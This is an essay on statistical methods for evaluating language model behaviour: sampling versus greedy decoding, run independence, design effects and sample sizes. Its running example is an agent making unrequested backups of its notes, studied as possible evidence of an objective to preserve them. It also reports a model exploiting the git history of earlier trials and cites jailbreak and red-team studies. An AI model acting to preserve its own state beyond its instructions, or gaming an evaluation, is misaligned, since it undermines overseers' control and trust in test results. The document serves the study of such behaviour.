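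Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) compared sampling with greedy decoding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. For each of three models, they sampled 1,024 replies to one harmful request and had a classifier score each reply for toxicity. The sampled replies were on average more toxic than the greedy one for all three models. This comparison is fair, but it covers only one request per model. Their results for all 100 requests use an upper confidence limit on the chance of a harmful reply. That limit is higher than the best estimate by design, so part of the gap between it and the greedy result comes from the choice of statistic.

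*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap and argues that testing only greedy replies creates an "illusion of robustness". For LLaMA-3.1-8B, 6 percent of attack prompts produced a harmful greedy reply, and 32 percent produced at least one harmful reply in eight samples. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the figures were 3 and 28 percent. Joshi and colleagues use the term "concealed risk" for prompts that look safe under greedy decoding but produce a harmful reply in at least one sample.

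These numbers are weak evidence about real models, because the caption to the results describes them as coming from simulations. They also compare one attempt with eight. If a reply is harmful with probability *q*, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *k* samples is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

By this formula, a backup rate of 37 percent gives a 98 percent chance of at least one backup in eight runs. The 28 percent figure for DeepSeek is consistent with about 4 to 28 percent of individual replies being harmful, depending on how the harmful replies are spread across prompts. The lower end is about one percentage point above the greedy rate of 3 percent. The eight-sample figure is the right measure of risk from an attacker who can keep asking until a harmful reply appears, but it isn't a recurrence rate.

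Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, faces a similar problem. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that models that seemed to have forgotten facts under greedy decoding could still produce them when sampled. By their account, greedy decoding never selects the first token of the forgotten answer, but once sampling does, the model assigns high probability to the rest.

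In one test, they used NPO, a common unlearning method, to try to make a model forget facts about invented authors. Afterward, 21 percent of single samples contained the answer, and 75 percent of questions had at least one such reply among 128 samples. But a control model that had never seen the answers reached 17 and 62 percent. Lucky guesses or scoring errors could therefore explain most of the apparent leakage, so the difference from the control is better evidence of leakage than the raw rate.

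Their results also show that sampling at a temperature of 1 can be almost greedy. With top-p at 0.2, leakage barely rose as they drew more samples at that temperature. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2. In the example with A, B and C, it would leave only A, and the backups would disappear as they do under greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding can hide an ability as well as a risk. *Scrouting* (2026) tested a model that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, the model scored 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with sampling at a temperature of 0.9. It had one attempt per task in both cases, so extra chances can't explain the gap. The main difference was that it committed to an answer on only 21 percent of tasks with greedy decoding, compared with 72 percent with sampling. When it did answer,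 it found slightly more of the right files with greedy decoding (52 percent) than with sampling (43 percent). A researcher who saw only the greedy score might have concluded that the model was bad at finding files, when its main problem was that it rarely gave an answer.

Greedy decoding can also produce a behaviour that is rare in samples. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) describes a math question that Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved with greedy decoding but got wrong in 89 percent of 128 samples. If the correct answer were the behaviour under study, the greedy run would have shown a behaviour that occurs in only about one sample in nine.

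### When greedy decoding is the right choice

Greedy decoding works well for regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has altered its output. On a server with batch-invariant kernels, a different greedy reply to the same prompt means something has changed, such as the weights, the software or the hidden instructions, so one run per prompt is enough. An unchanged reply is less informative. In the two-token example, an update that raised the chance of a backup from 0.37 to 0.49 would leave the greedy reply the same, but a later increase to 0.51 would move the greedy count from 0 to 100.

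It also helps with debugging, because an engineer can repeat a failed run while changing one part of the system at a time. Joshi and colleagues accept both uses but oppose making identical outputs the normal goal. A sampled run with a recorded seed can also be used for debugging if the numerical environment stays fixed, and it lets the engineer study failures that never occur under greedy decoding.

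Greedy decoding can be good enough for comparisons that average over many prompts. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that unlearning methods ranked nearly the same under sampling as under greedy decoding, though the amount of leakage changed. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) checked its single greedy choices against 20 samples per prompt at a temperature of 1. Its main finding, that a model relied too much on certain details, held under both methods. Greedy decoding can give the right ranking or direction of an effect even when it gives the wrong rate for a particular prompt.

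Researchers may need neither method when they're studying whether a model outputs one exact text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* calculates the probability that a model will reproduce a given passage by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. This takes a single forward pass and uses less compute than generating the passage greedily. It wouldn't work for the backups, because a model can make a backup in too many ways to list.

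Finally, some products run at a temperature of 0, so their users get the greedy reply. A team that studies such a product should test it at that setting, since a rate measured at a temperature of 1 would describe behaviour that users rarely see. The team should first confirm that the setting takes effect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) chose a temperature of 0.5, but three of its reasoning models may have run at a different one, and the service that passed on the requests did not report the actual temperature.

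Even at a temperature of 0, a product has a backup rate, because users word their requests differently. To estimate it, the team can collect 100 realistic versions of the task and run each once. If 37 of those runs contain a backup, about 37 percent of similar requests should lead to one, although a user who repeats a request will nearly always get the same result.

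## Which runs count as independent, and how many are needed

Running one prompt 100 times measures how much the results vary on that prompt, while running 100 prompts once each measures how the model does across prompts. Both give 100 results, but either set may hold much less information than 100 independent observations would.

### What independence means

Two runs are independent if, for someone who already knows the model's weights, the prompt and the settings, learning how one run ended would not change the probability of any outcome in the other. If θ stands for the weights, prompt and settings, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the outcomes of the two runs, the condition is:

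P(Y₂ | Y₁, θ) = P(Y₂ | θ)

The runs are independent only given the backup rate θ, because an observer who doesn't know θ learns about it from every run. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. They should assign a probability of 1/2 to a backup in the first run and, after seeing one, 2/3 to a backup in the second. The first run has no effect on the second, but it is evidence about the rate that applies to both, which is why counting backups is useful.

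Separate runs of a model have no memory of one another, but they are not necessarily independent. If two runs of the same prompt use the same seed on a server that repeats its arithmetic exactly, they produce the same text, so the second run adds no information.

Runs of one model can be independent even though they share an origin. In Lin's example, a study that analyses 1,000 completions as 1,000 participants reports confidence intervals that are too narrow. The completions may be good independent draws for estimating one model's rate, but averaging them does not remove a mistake they all share. The average of many people's guesses is often accurate because their errors differ. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) mentions that language models have failed to reproduce this effect because their errors are not independent.

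### Seeds, stored replies and shared calls

Two runs that share a seed remain partly dependent even if rounding changes a token in one of them, because everything before that token is the same in both.

Researchers can easily reuse a seed by accident. According to vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility*, the seed defaults to 0 in the V1 engine, and users cannot leave it unset. WoosukKwon (2025), who proposed this default, explained in the pull request that GPUs sharing the work on one model could each draw a different token if they had no common seed. This breaks speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them.

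The random generator advances with every draw, so 100 runs within one launch of vLLM will normally differ. If a team restarts the software before each run to get a clean start, the generator begins from the same point every time. WoosukKwon warned that the first few outputs can match across restarts, though full consistency needs a further setting. Two teams that both keep the default seed could also collect partly the same sample and mistake the overlap for a replication. Giving each run its own recorded seed avoids both problems. A team can also search its results for exact duplicates, since two long replies at a temperature of 1 almost never match by chance.

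A stored reply that a server returns twice also counts as one observation. *A validity-guided workflow* distinguishes prompt caching from response caching. Prompt caching (the prefix caching described earlier) still generates a new reply, so it does not make the outcomes dependent in any important way. Response caching returns the old reply whenever an identical request arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses when the guide appeared, but a research team's own software might. The guide suggests disabling response caching or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Disabling it is cleaner, because the identifiers turn one prompt into 100 slightly different ones, and models can react to small changes.

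Some APIs can return several completions from a single call. These are independent if the server draws separate random numbers for each, even though it processes the prompt only once. Ten answers requested within one reply are not independent, because the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones.

An agent's run consists of multiple calls. Suppose the team saves a run halfway through and generates ten continuations from that point. The continuations are independent given the saved half, but not given only the prompt, because all ten share whatever happened in the first half. For example, if the agent had already found a script that deletes old notes, it would be more likely to make a backup in all ten.

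Greedy runs that differ only by rounding may be dependent too. Runs sent close together may be processed under similar server loads, and then one run's text helps predict the next run's text. Spacing the runs out could make them independent, but they would still be a poor sample of the model's behaviour at a temperature of 1.

### Faulty servers and shared files

Even runs with carefully chosen seeds can be dependent because of a fault the team cannot see. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which degraded the replies. The error affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after the company changed its load balancing. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests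 were likely to go there too.

Two other bugs changed the sampling. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The other came from an approximate version of top-k, which sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Neither bug would have changed a customer's record of the model name, temperature and top-p. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

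Sticky routing matters most within an agent's run, which makes many requests in a row. If it also sent separate runs to the same server, the count of backups would vary much more. For example, if 16 percent of servers are faulty, and the backup rate is 10 percent on those and 37 percent on the rest, the expected count is about 33 in 100 runs whether or not the runs share a server. The standard deviation of the count is 4.7 if each run goes to a server at random, and 10.9 if all 100 runs go to one randomly chosen server.

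The scatter within those 100 runs would not reveal the fault, because the runs would look like independent draws with an unusual rate. In a sense they would be independent draws, if θ included the state of the server, but the team wants to know about the model, not the server's state that afternoon. Splitting the runs across several days and comparing the daily counts would give the team some chance of noticing the fault.

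Runs can also influence each other through files they can write to. A file that every run reads but none can change is harmless, because it is part of the task, like the prompt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a record of changes to code, from previous trials. In the backup experiment, a copy that an earlier run left in the folder could raise the count if the model follows that example in later runs, or lower it if the model treats the notes as already safe.

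Runs can also interfere with one another without exchanging information. Anthropic warns that trials are not independent if they fail because of the same limit in the environment, such as too little memory. If 100 runs share a disk with room for only 30 backups, the 31st backup will fail for a reason unrelated to the model. Each run therefore needs its own clean copy of the environment and enough resources to finish.

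### Sharing random numbers on purpose

Sharing seeds can help when comparing two models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, begin with two models that are identical, though the evaluator doesn't know it. If each model uses its own random numbers, one will give better answers on some prompts by luck, and it may take many runs to establish that they are equally good. When they share random numbers, they give the same answers, so the measured difference is zero from the first run.

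The benefit extends to models that are merely similar. Let A be 1 if one model makes a backup and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the other. Then:

Var(A − B, separate seeds) = Var(A − B, shared seeds) + 2 Cov(A, B)

Cov(A, B) is the covariance under shared seeds, which is positive when the same random numbers tend to lead both models to a backup. Suppose a single choice between two tokens decides the outcome, and the two models' backup rates are 37 and 26 percent. With a suitable sampler, the second model makes a backup only on seeds where the first does too, so the models differ on 11 percent of seeds. The variance of the difference is 0.098, compared with 0.426 for separate seeds, so sharing seeds gives the same precision with 77 percent fewer runs.

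That is close to the best result that Corvelo Benz and colleagues found. On three standard tests, with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, shared random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent. They expect the method to work best for closely related models, such as a model and its fine-tuned version, and it assumes the models share a vocabulary. The saving would probably be smaller for long agent runs, because once two runs differ by a token, the same random numbers apply to different texts and no longer push both models towards the same outcome.

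Sharing seeds across models affects how their runs are paired, but not either model's own rate. Each model still needs a different seed for each of its runs, and the analysis has to compare the runs in pairs. The pairing can matter more when a judge picks the better of two replies. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, shared and separate random numbers can produce different rankings from these judgments, even with unlimited samples.

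### What counts as one observation

Even when every run is independent given the prompt, the number of runs may be the wrong sample size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example from network research. A simulation sends a million packets, all in one run with one network layout and one seed, so the researcher has observed a single experimental unit a million times. Treating such results as independent is pseudoreplication. The guide recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions and counting units at that level.

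In the backup experiment, what counts as an independent unit depends on the claim. If the claim is about one prompt, each run draws a new outcome and counts as a unit, so 100 runs are a sample of 100. If the claim is about office tasks in general, the prompt is the unit, and 100 runs of one prompt are a sample of one. If the claim is about language models in general, the model is the unit, and the team has a sample of one however many prompts it uses.

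*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies this rule to a model that gives harmful answers after training on a narrow set of bad advice. The main tests include 50 answers to each of eight standard questions. Nadaf treats the question as the unit of analysis because answers to the same question are correlated, so counting all 400 separately would exaggerate the evidence.

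The independent unit can also be larger than a prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an expert who tries 100 ways to make a model misbehave, basing each attempt on the last. The 100 attempts count as one trial because they depend on one another. A second trial would have to start over with another expert or seed and carry over nothing from the first.

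A published safety result shows how much can depend on the choice of unit. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic described the model's testing and reported that the model's responses to four of 328 held-out prompts were more harmful than a fixed refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the rate is 1.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,640. The rate per response is closer to what a user experiences, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 gives the low end of that range, which is correct only if each of the four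 had exactly one harmful response. That seems unlikely, because the card describes one case in which about half the sampled responses went wrong.

### The design effect

Correlation within groups reduces the value of a sample by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two runs from the same group. When the groups are prompts, ρ is also the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, every prompt has the same backup rate, the design effect is 1, and every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always or never leads to a backup, the design effect is *m*, and a prompt's *m* runs count as one.

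Suppose the team runs 20 office prompts 50 times each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7, so the 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 64 independent runs. With an average backup rate of 37 percent, the standard error is 6 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give 1.5 points.

Repeating those 20 prompts more often would hardly help, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Running 64 different prompts once each would be about as informative as the original 1,000 runs.

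A correlation of 0.3 is fairly low compared with what researchers have measured. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models up to 64 times per question on two sets of tasks. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. At a correlation of 0.7, the team's 1,000 runs would carry only as much information as 28 independent runs.

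Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task. This is compatible with the design effect. A consistent agent gives nearly the same result on every rerun, so the reruns add little information about other tasks.

The formula also applies to continuations from a saved run. In the earlier example of a forking token, the chance of a backup is 0.60 after one token and 0.14 after the other. This makes ρ about 0.23 for runs that share the token. Ten continuations then have a design effect of 3.0 and give about as much information as three fresh runs.

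Prompts can also form groups, such as 25 written from one template. With a correlation of 0.1 within each template, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped test prompts by similar meaning and estimated that the usual practice overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Their method assumes that prompts in the same group have the same success rate, which is not always true. For example, treating Kozachek and Srivastava's paraphrases of "Do what you want" as copies of one prompt would have hidden the large effect of the wording. A team can check this assumption by running several prompts from each template and measuring how much their success rates differ.

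### What reruns can buy

Miller's division of the variance into a part from the prompts and a part from sampling shows how far reruns can help. If a team runs *n* prompts *K* times each, the variance of the average rate is:

variance = (variance between prompts + average sampling variance / K) / n

In Miller's true-or-false example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance with *K* runs per prompt, compared with the variance from running each prompt once, is:

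(1 + 2/K) / 3

Two runs per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. Even unlimited reruns would cut it by only two thirds. In general, reruns can remove at most 1 − ρ of the variance, which is 70 percent when ρ is 0.3.

*GYROval* cites a similar result for a generalizability coefficient, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how dependably a score would carry over to new conditions. Increasing the number of runs from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

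A team with a fixed budget should therefore use as many prompts as it can and run each only a few times. Mustahsan and colleagues find that, with 400 runs in total, 100 prompts with 4 runs each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 prompts with 40 runs each. They assume the variance between prompts is five times the sampling variance. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured. At a correlation of 0.3 the reduction is still 61 percent, so the advice doesn't depend on that assumption.

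A team still needs reruns to measure the rate on one particular prompt and to estimate ρ, which requires at least two runs of some prompts. Reruns are also the only way to collect more data once the team runs out of suitable prompts.

Many published standard errors use the wrong count. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that divides by the total number of runs, which contradicts their own analysis of variance if the claim is about tasks beyond those tested. For the 20 office prompts, that formula would make the standard error about four times too small.

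Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for correlation without requiring a value for ρ. The squared standard error starts from the usual one and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

*N* is the total number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results *i* and *j* from the same group. If results in a group tend to be above or below the average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same 250 math questions in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

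A simpler method works when every prompt has the same number of runs. The team calculates the backup rate for each of its 20 prompts, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of 20. The resulting standard error is about 6 points in the example, the same as the design-effect method gives. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for another option, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random, with all their runs, and records how much the average changes.

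All these methods become unreliable when there are few groups. *A validity-guided workflow* warns that the usual clustered standard errors can be too small with fewer than about 20 groups, and that with fewer than five, researchers should only describe their results. *GYROval* cites a stricter minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent may have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent. An experiment with 20 prompts is therefore near the bottom of the acceptable range, however many times each prompt is run.

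### How many runs a rate needs

The simplest calculation concerns one prompt and independent runs. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of runs, the Wilson interval, one of two that Chandrahas's software offers for yes-or-no results, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 37 backups in 100 runs, the interval is about 28–47 percent. If the observed rate stayed at 37 percent, 400 runs would narrow the interval to 32–42 percent, and 1,000 would narrow it to 34–40 percent. Halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

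The software's other interval, Clopper-Pearson, is exact but usually a little wider. Both intervals assume independent results. Kaur therefore advises against correcting for correlation by putting an effective sample size, such as 64 instead of 1,000, into the exact formula, which needs a whole number of actual trials. A beta-binomial model accounts for the correlation directly by letting the rate vary from prompt to prompt.

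When a behaviour never appears, the useful figure is the highest rate that remains plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of not seeing the behaviour in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent, so rates up to about 3 percent remain plausible. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, rates up to 0.57 percent remain plausible.

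Seeing no backups is much less reassuring when runs are correlated. Zero backups in 1,000 independent runs would put the rate below 0.3 percent. But suppose that one office prompt in 20 always leads to a backup and the others never do, so the average rate is 5 percent. If a team spreads 1,000 runs over 20 randomly selected prompts, there is a 36 percent chance that none of those prompts leads to a backup. The team would then see no backups and might report an upper limit of 0.3 percent, less than a tenth of the true rate.

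### How many runs a comparison needs

The second team found 26 backups, and the Wilson interval for its rate is 18 to 35 percent. This overlaps with the first team's interval, but overlap alone does not show whether the two rates differ. An interval for the difference between the rates is a better test. It runs from about −2 to 24 percentage points, so the results are compatible with no difference and also with a very large one.

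To plan a better comparison, the teams can calculate the number of runs that each arm needs, where an arm is one of the two groups of runs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 percent. The table gives approximate results for several gaps.

| True rates | Gap in points | Runs per arm |
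|---|---|---|
| 37% and 17% | 20 | 75 |
| 37% and 26% | 11 | 280 |
| 37% and 32% | 5 | 1,400 |
| 37% and 35% | 2 | 9,000 |

With 100 runs each, the two teams had about a 39 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 37 and 26 percent. The difference in the bottom row is about as large as the shift that a shared rounding error might cause, so an experiment with a few hundred runs is unlikely to detect such a shift.

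Comparing rates of rare behaviours requires especially large samples. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a new model has halved the rate from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 3,700 prompts for each model, even with a one-sided test.

These figures are for independent observations. If the teams want to compare rates across office tasks, each with its own random selection of prompts and 50 runs per prompt, they need 280 × 15.7, or about 4,400, runs per arm instead of 280, which means 88 prompts per arm. With one run per prompt, 280 prompts per arm would be enough.

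Using the same prompts in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed, because a prompt that often leads to a backup in one arm will probably do so in the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between questions "data noise" and the variation between repeated answers "prediction noise", and explains that comparing models question by question can remove much of the data noise. In one of Miller's examples, the scores have no sampling noise and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing the scores then halves the variance of the difference by the example's own numbers, although Miller's paper gives the reduction as a third. For the comparison of one prompt at rates of 37 and 26 percent, using the same random numbers in both arms could at best reduce the runs needed per arm from 280 to about 65.

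More comparisons bring more chances of a false alarm. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. A backup team that tries eleven temperatures and reports only the most striking pair has the same problem with a much smaller sample.

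A team that doesn't know what rates to expect can run a small pilot and put its results into the formulas. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also accepts adding runs until summary figures such as the average settle as a justification for the number of runs. *A validity-guided workflow* suggests a more exact rule, which is to choose an interval width in advance and stop on reaching it. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes statistically significant would be a mistake, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. A steady average shows only that the rate has settled under the current conditions, so if the server is faulty, more runs would make the wrong rate look steadier.

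## When a recurring aim is evidence of a shared objective

Once the team has a reliable backup rate, it still has to decide what the rate is evidence for. The argument from 37 backups to a shared objective has three premises:

1. The runs were independent, so no run copied another.
2. The sampling settings represent the use that the team cares about.
3. Nothing in the prompt or in the model's habits explains why so many runs match.

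If all three hold, the conclusion is that the instances share an objective, such as preserving their notes.

Separate seeds, clean folders and a suitable temperature can satisfy the first two premises, but not the third. Fresh instances of one model share weights, so they tend to agree on whatever those weights make likely, including things that serve no purpose.

### Requests for a random choice

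In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between options when they had no reason to prefer any of them. They ran each of 200 items 50 times at a temperature of 1 and asked for the choice without any reasoning. When asked for an integer from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same integer in all 50 runs. If all 21 integers had been equally likely, the probability of 50 matching answers would have been about 1 in 6 × 10⁶⁴. This rules out luck far more firmly than 37 backups could, but nobody would conclude that the model has an objective involving that integer.

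Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, found similar collapses when the requests were closer to ordinary work. They called each model 1,000 separate times at a temperature of 1, asking for a quiz question or a description of a person in a coat and stating how often each option should appear. The table shows some of the most lopsided results from the two studies.

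| Model | Choice | Most common answer | Share requested | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Integer from −10 to 10 | One integer | 4.8% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Gender of the person | Female | 50.5% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Colour of the coat | Green | 14.3% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Position of the correct quiz answer | C | 25% | 54.6% |

In their main test, Zhao, Du and Wang asked 11 models for single numbers from 15 statistical distributions, again with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten models failed on every distribution, and the other passed on one. On a task that should have produced a 1 in 70 percent of calls and a 0 in the rest, five models were off by 0.32, about the error a model would make by always answering 1. This suggests that the models failed because each fresh instance tended to give the most typical result, which looks reasonable in a single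 call but produces a very poor random sample over 1,000 calls.

The models did slightly better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, where they could take the earlier numbers into account. With this method, the best model passed for 40 percent of the distributions, but the median pass rate was only 7 percent.

With 1,000 samples, a model can fail a statistical test because of a fairly small deviation. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient test on 448 tasks, with 100 separate queries per task at a temperature of 1. A model failed a task only if a correct random source would produce a mismatch that large less than once in 10,000 attempts. No model passed more than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7 percent, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed 17.7 percent, so the collapse is not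 simply a sign of a weak model.

A detail that the researcher overlooks can also produce a match. One item from Zheng and colleagues showed four roses in a row, identical except for a 1 percent blur along the edge of the third, too slight for people to notice in casual viewing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that rose in 44 of 50 runs in English and in all 50 in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the blur, but a habit of choosing the third option would produce the same result. Moving the blur to another rose would show which explanation is right.

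### Narrow output after training

Much of this sameness seems to come from alignment tuning, the training that turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure it with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

*H* is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole replies, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and *N* is the number of tokens in a reply. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. In the Llama models tested, tuning reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of a reply, for example from 12 to 1.2.

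A branching factor of 1.2 still allows varied wording, since over 100 tokens it corresponds to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, equally likely replies. The factor is an average, so most steps can be nearly certain while a few have several plausible next tokens.

Yang and colleagues argue that tuning mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations that it could already produce. In one experiment, a small tuned model supplied a single word wherever a large untuned model was unsure of its next word, mostly near the start of the reply. This lowered the untuned model's branching factor. If a few stock opening words can narrow a model's output this way, very similar replies need not reflect an objective acquired in training.

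*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) gives a reason to expect models to have some habits whatever the prompt. Three large models had uneven next-token distributions even when the prompt was empty or consisted of random characters or nonsense syllables. On Hryszko's measure, 87 to 89 percent of the unevenness seen with ordinary text remained. Hryszko also reports that temperature made almost no difference to these models, but the measurements describe the distribution before sampling, so they are weak evidence about how much sampled answers would vary.

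Suppose a model gives its favourite integer a probability of 99.9 percent at a temperature of 1, and the other 20 integers share the rest equally. By the odds rule, the favourite still has a probability of about 88 percent at a temperature of 2. A team that doubled the temperature and kept getting the same integer would have learned that its logit was much higher than the others, but this would not show whether the integer serves a purpose.

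Accuracy tests show a similar insensitivity, though less than Yang and colleagues suggest. On science questions, they compared a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 with a setting of 1 for both. At the higher settings, the tuned Llama-3-70B lost 3 percent of its accuracy and the untuned version lost 19 percent. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 percent and the untuned version lost 31 percent. Tuning reduced the loss at both sizes, but the tuned 8B model's loss still exceeds the "typically < 10%" that they give for tuned models.

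Open-ended requests can produce narrow output too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

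At a temperature of 2, 61.2 percent of pairs still exceeded 0.8. However, that test also used min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's, in this case 0.1. If the software applied temperature first, min-p would have removed any token less than a hundredth as likely as the top one at a temperature of 1. The test therefore shows that replies stay similar under this combination of settings, but they might vary more without min-p.

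Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compare these scores only with a weak baseline, the similarity of replies to unrelated requests. That similarity is about 0.11, so almost any two sensible replies to the same request will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired replies that answered the same request with different ideas. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

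They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Without a matching set of human replies, we can't tell whether the models' metaphors are less varied than people's. The backup team also lacks a human comparison. If careful office workers would copy the notes in 40 percent of cases, the model's 37 percent would need no special explanation.

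The same caution applies when several companies' models show the same behaviour. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page. Models trained on similar text, or on one another's output, can behave alike. If models from five companies all made backups, that would therefore be weaker evidence of a common objective than five independent findings.

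### Why more runs of the same prompt do not help

A habit here means a tendency to take a certain action in a certain kind of situation, regardless of what the action achieves. An objective is a tendency to bring about a certain outcome through whichever available action will achieve it. A model with the objective of keeping its notes will try another way to keep them if copying doesn't work.

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should shift the odds between these explanations:

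odds after = odds before × P(result | objective) / P(result | habit)

If both explanations predict a backup rate of 37 percent for the original prompt, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between them stay the same after 100 runs or 100,000. Extra runs make the estimate of the rate more precise but don't help show which explanation is right.

A version of the task for which the explanations predict different results is far more informative. Suppose the team makes it clear that nothing will delete the notes. The habit explanation still predicts copies in 37 percent of runs, while the objective explanation predicts them in, say, 10 percent. If 7 of 20 runs contain a copy, that result is about 90 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. This ratio depends on the assumed 10 percent, so the team should write down its predictions before it sees the results.

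### Tests that separate a habit from an objective

The table applies this approach to the backup experiment. Its predictions assume that the model notices each change and understands what it means.

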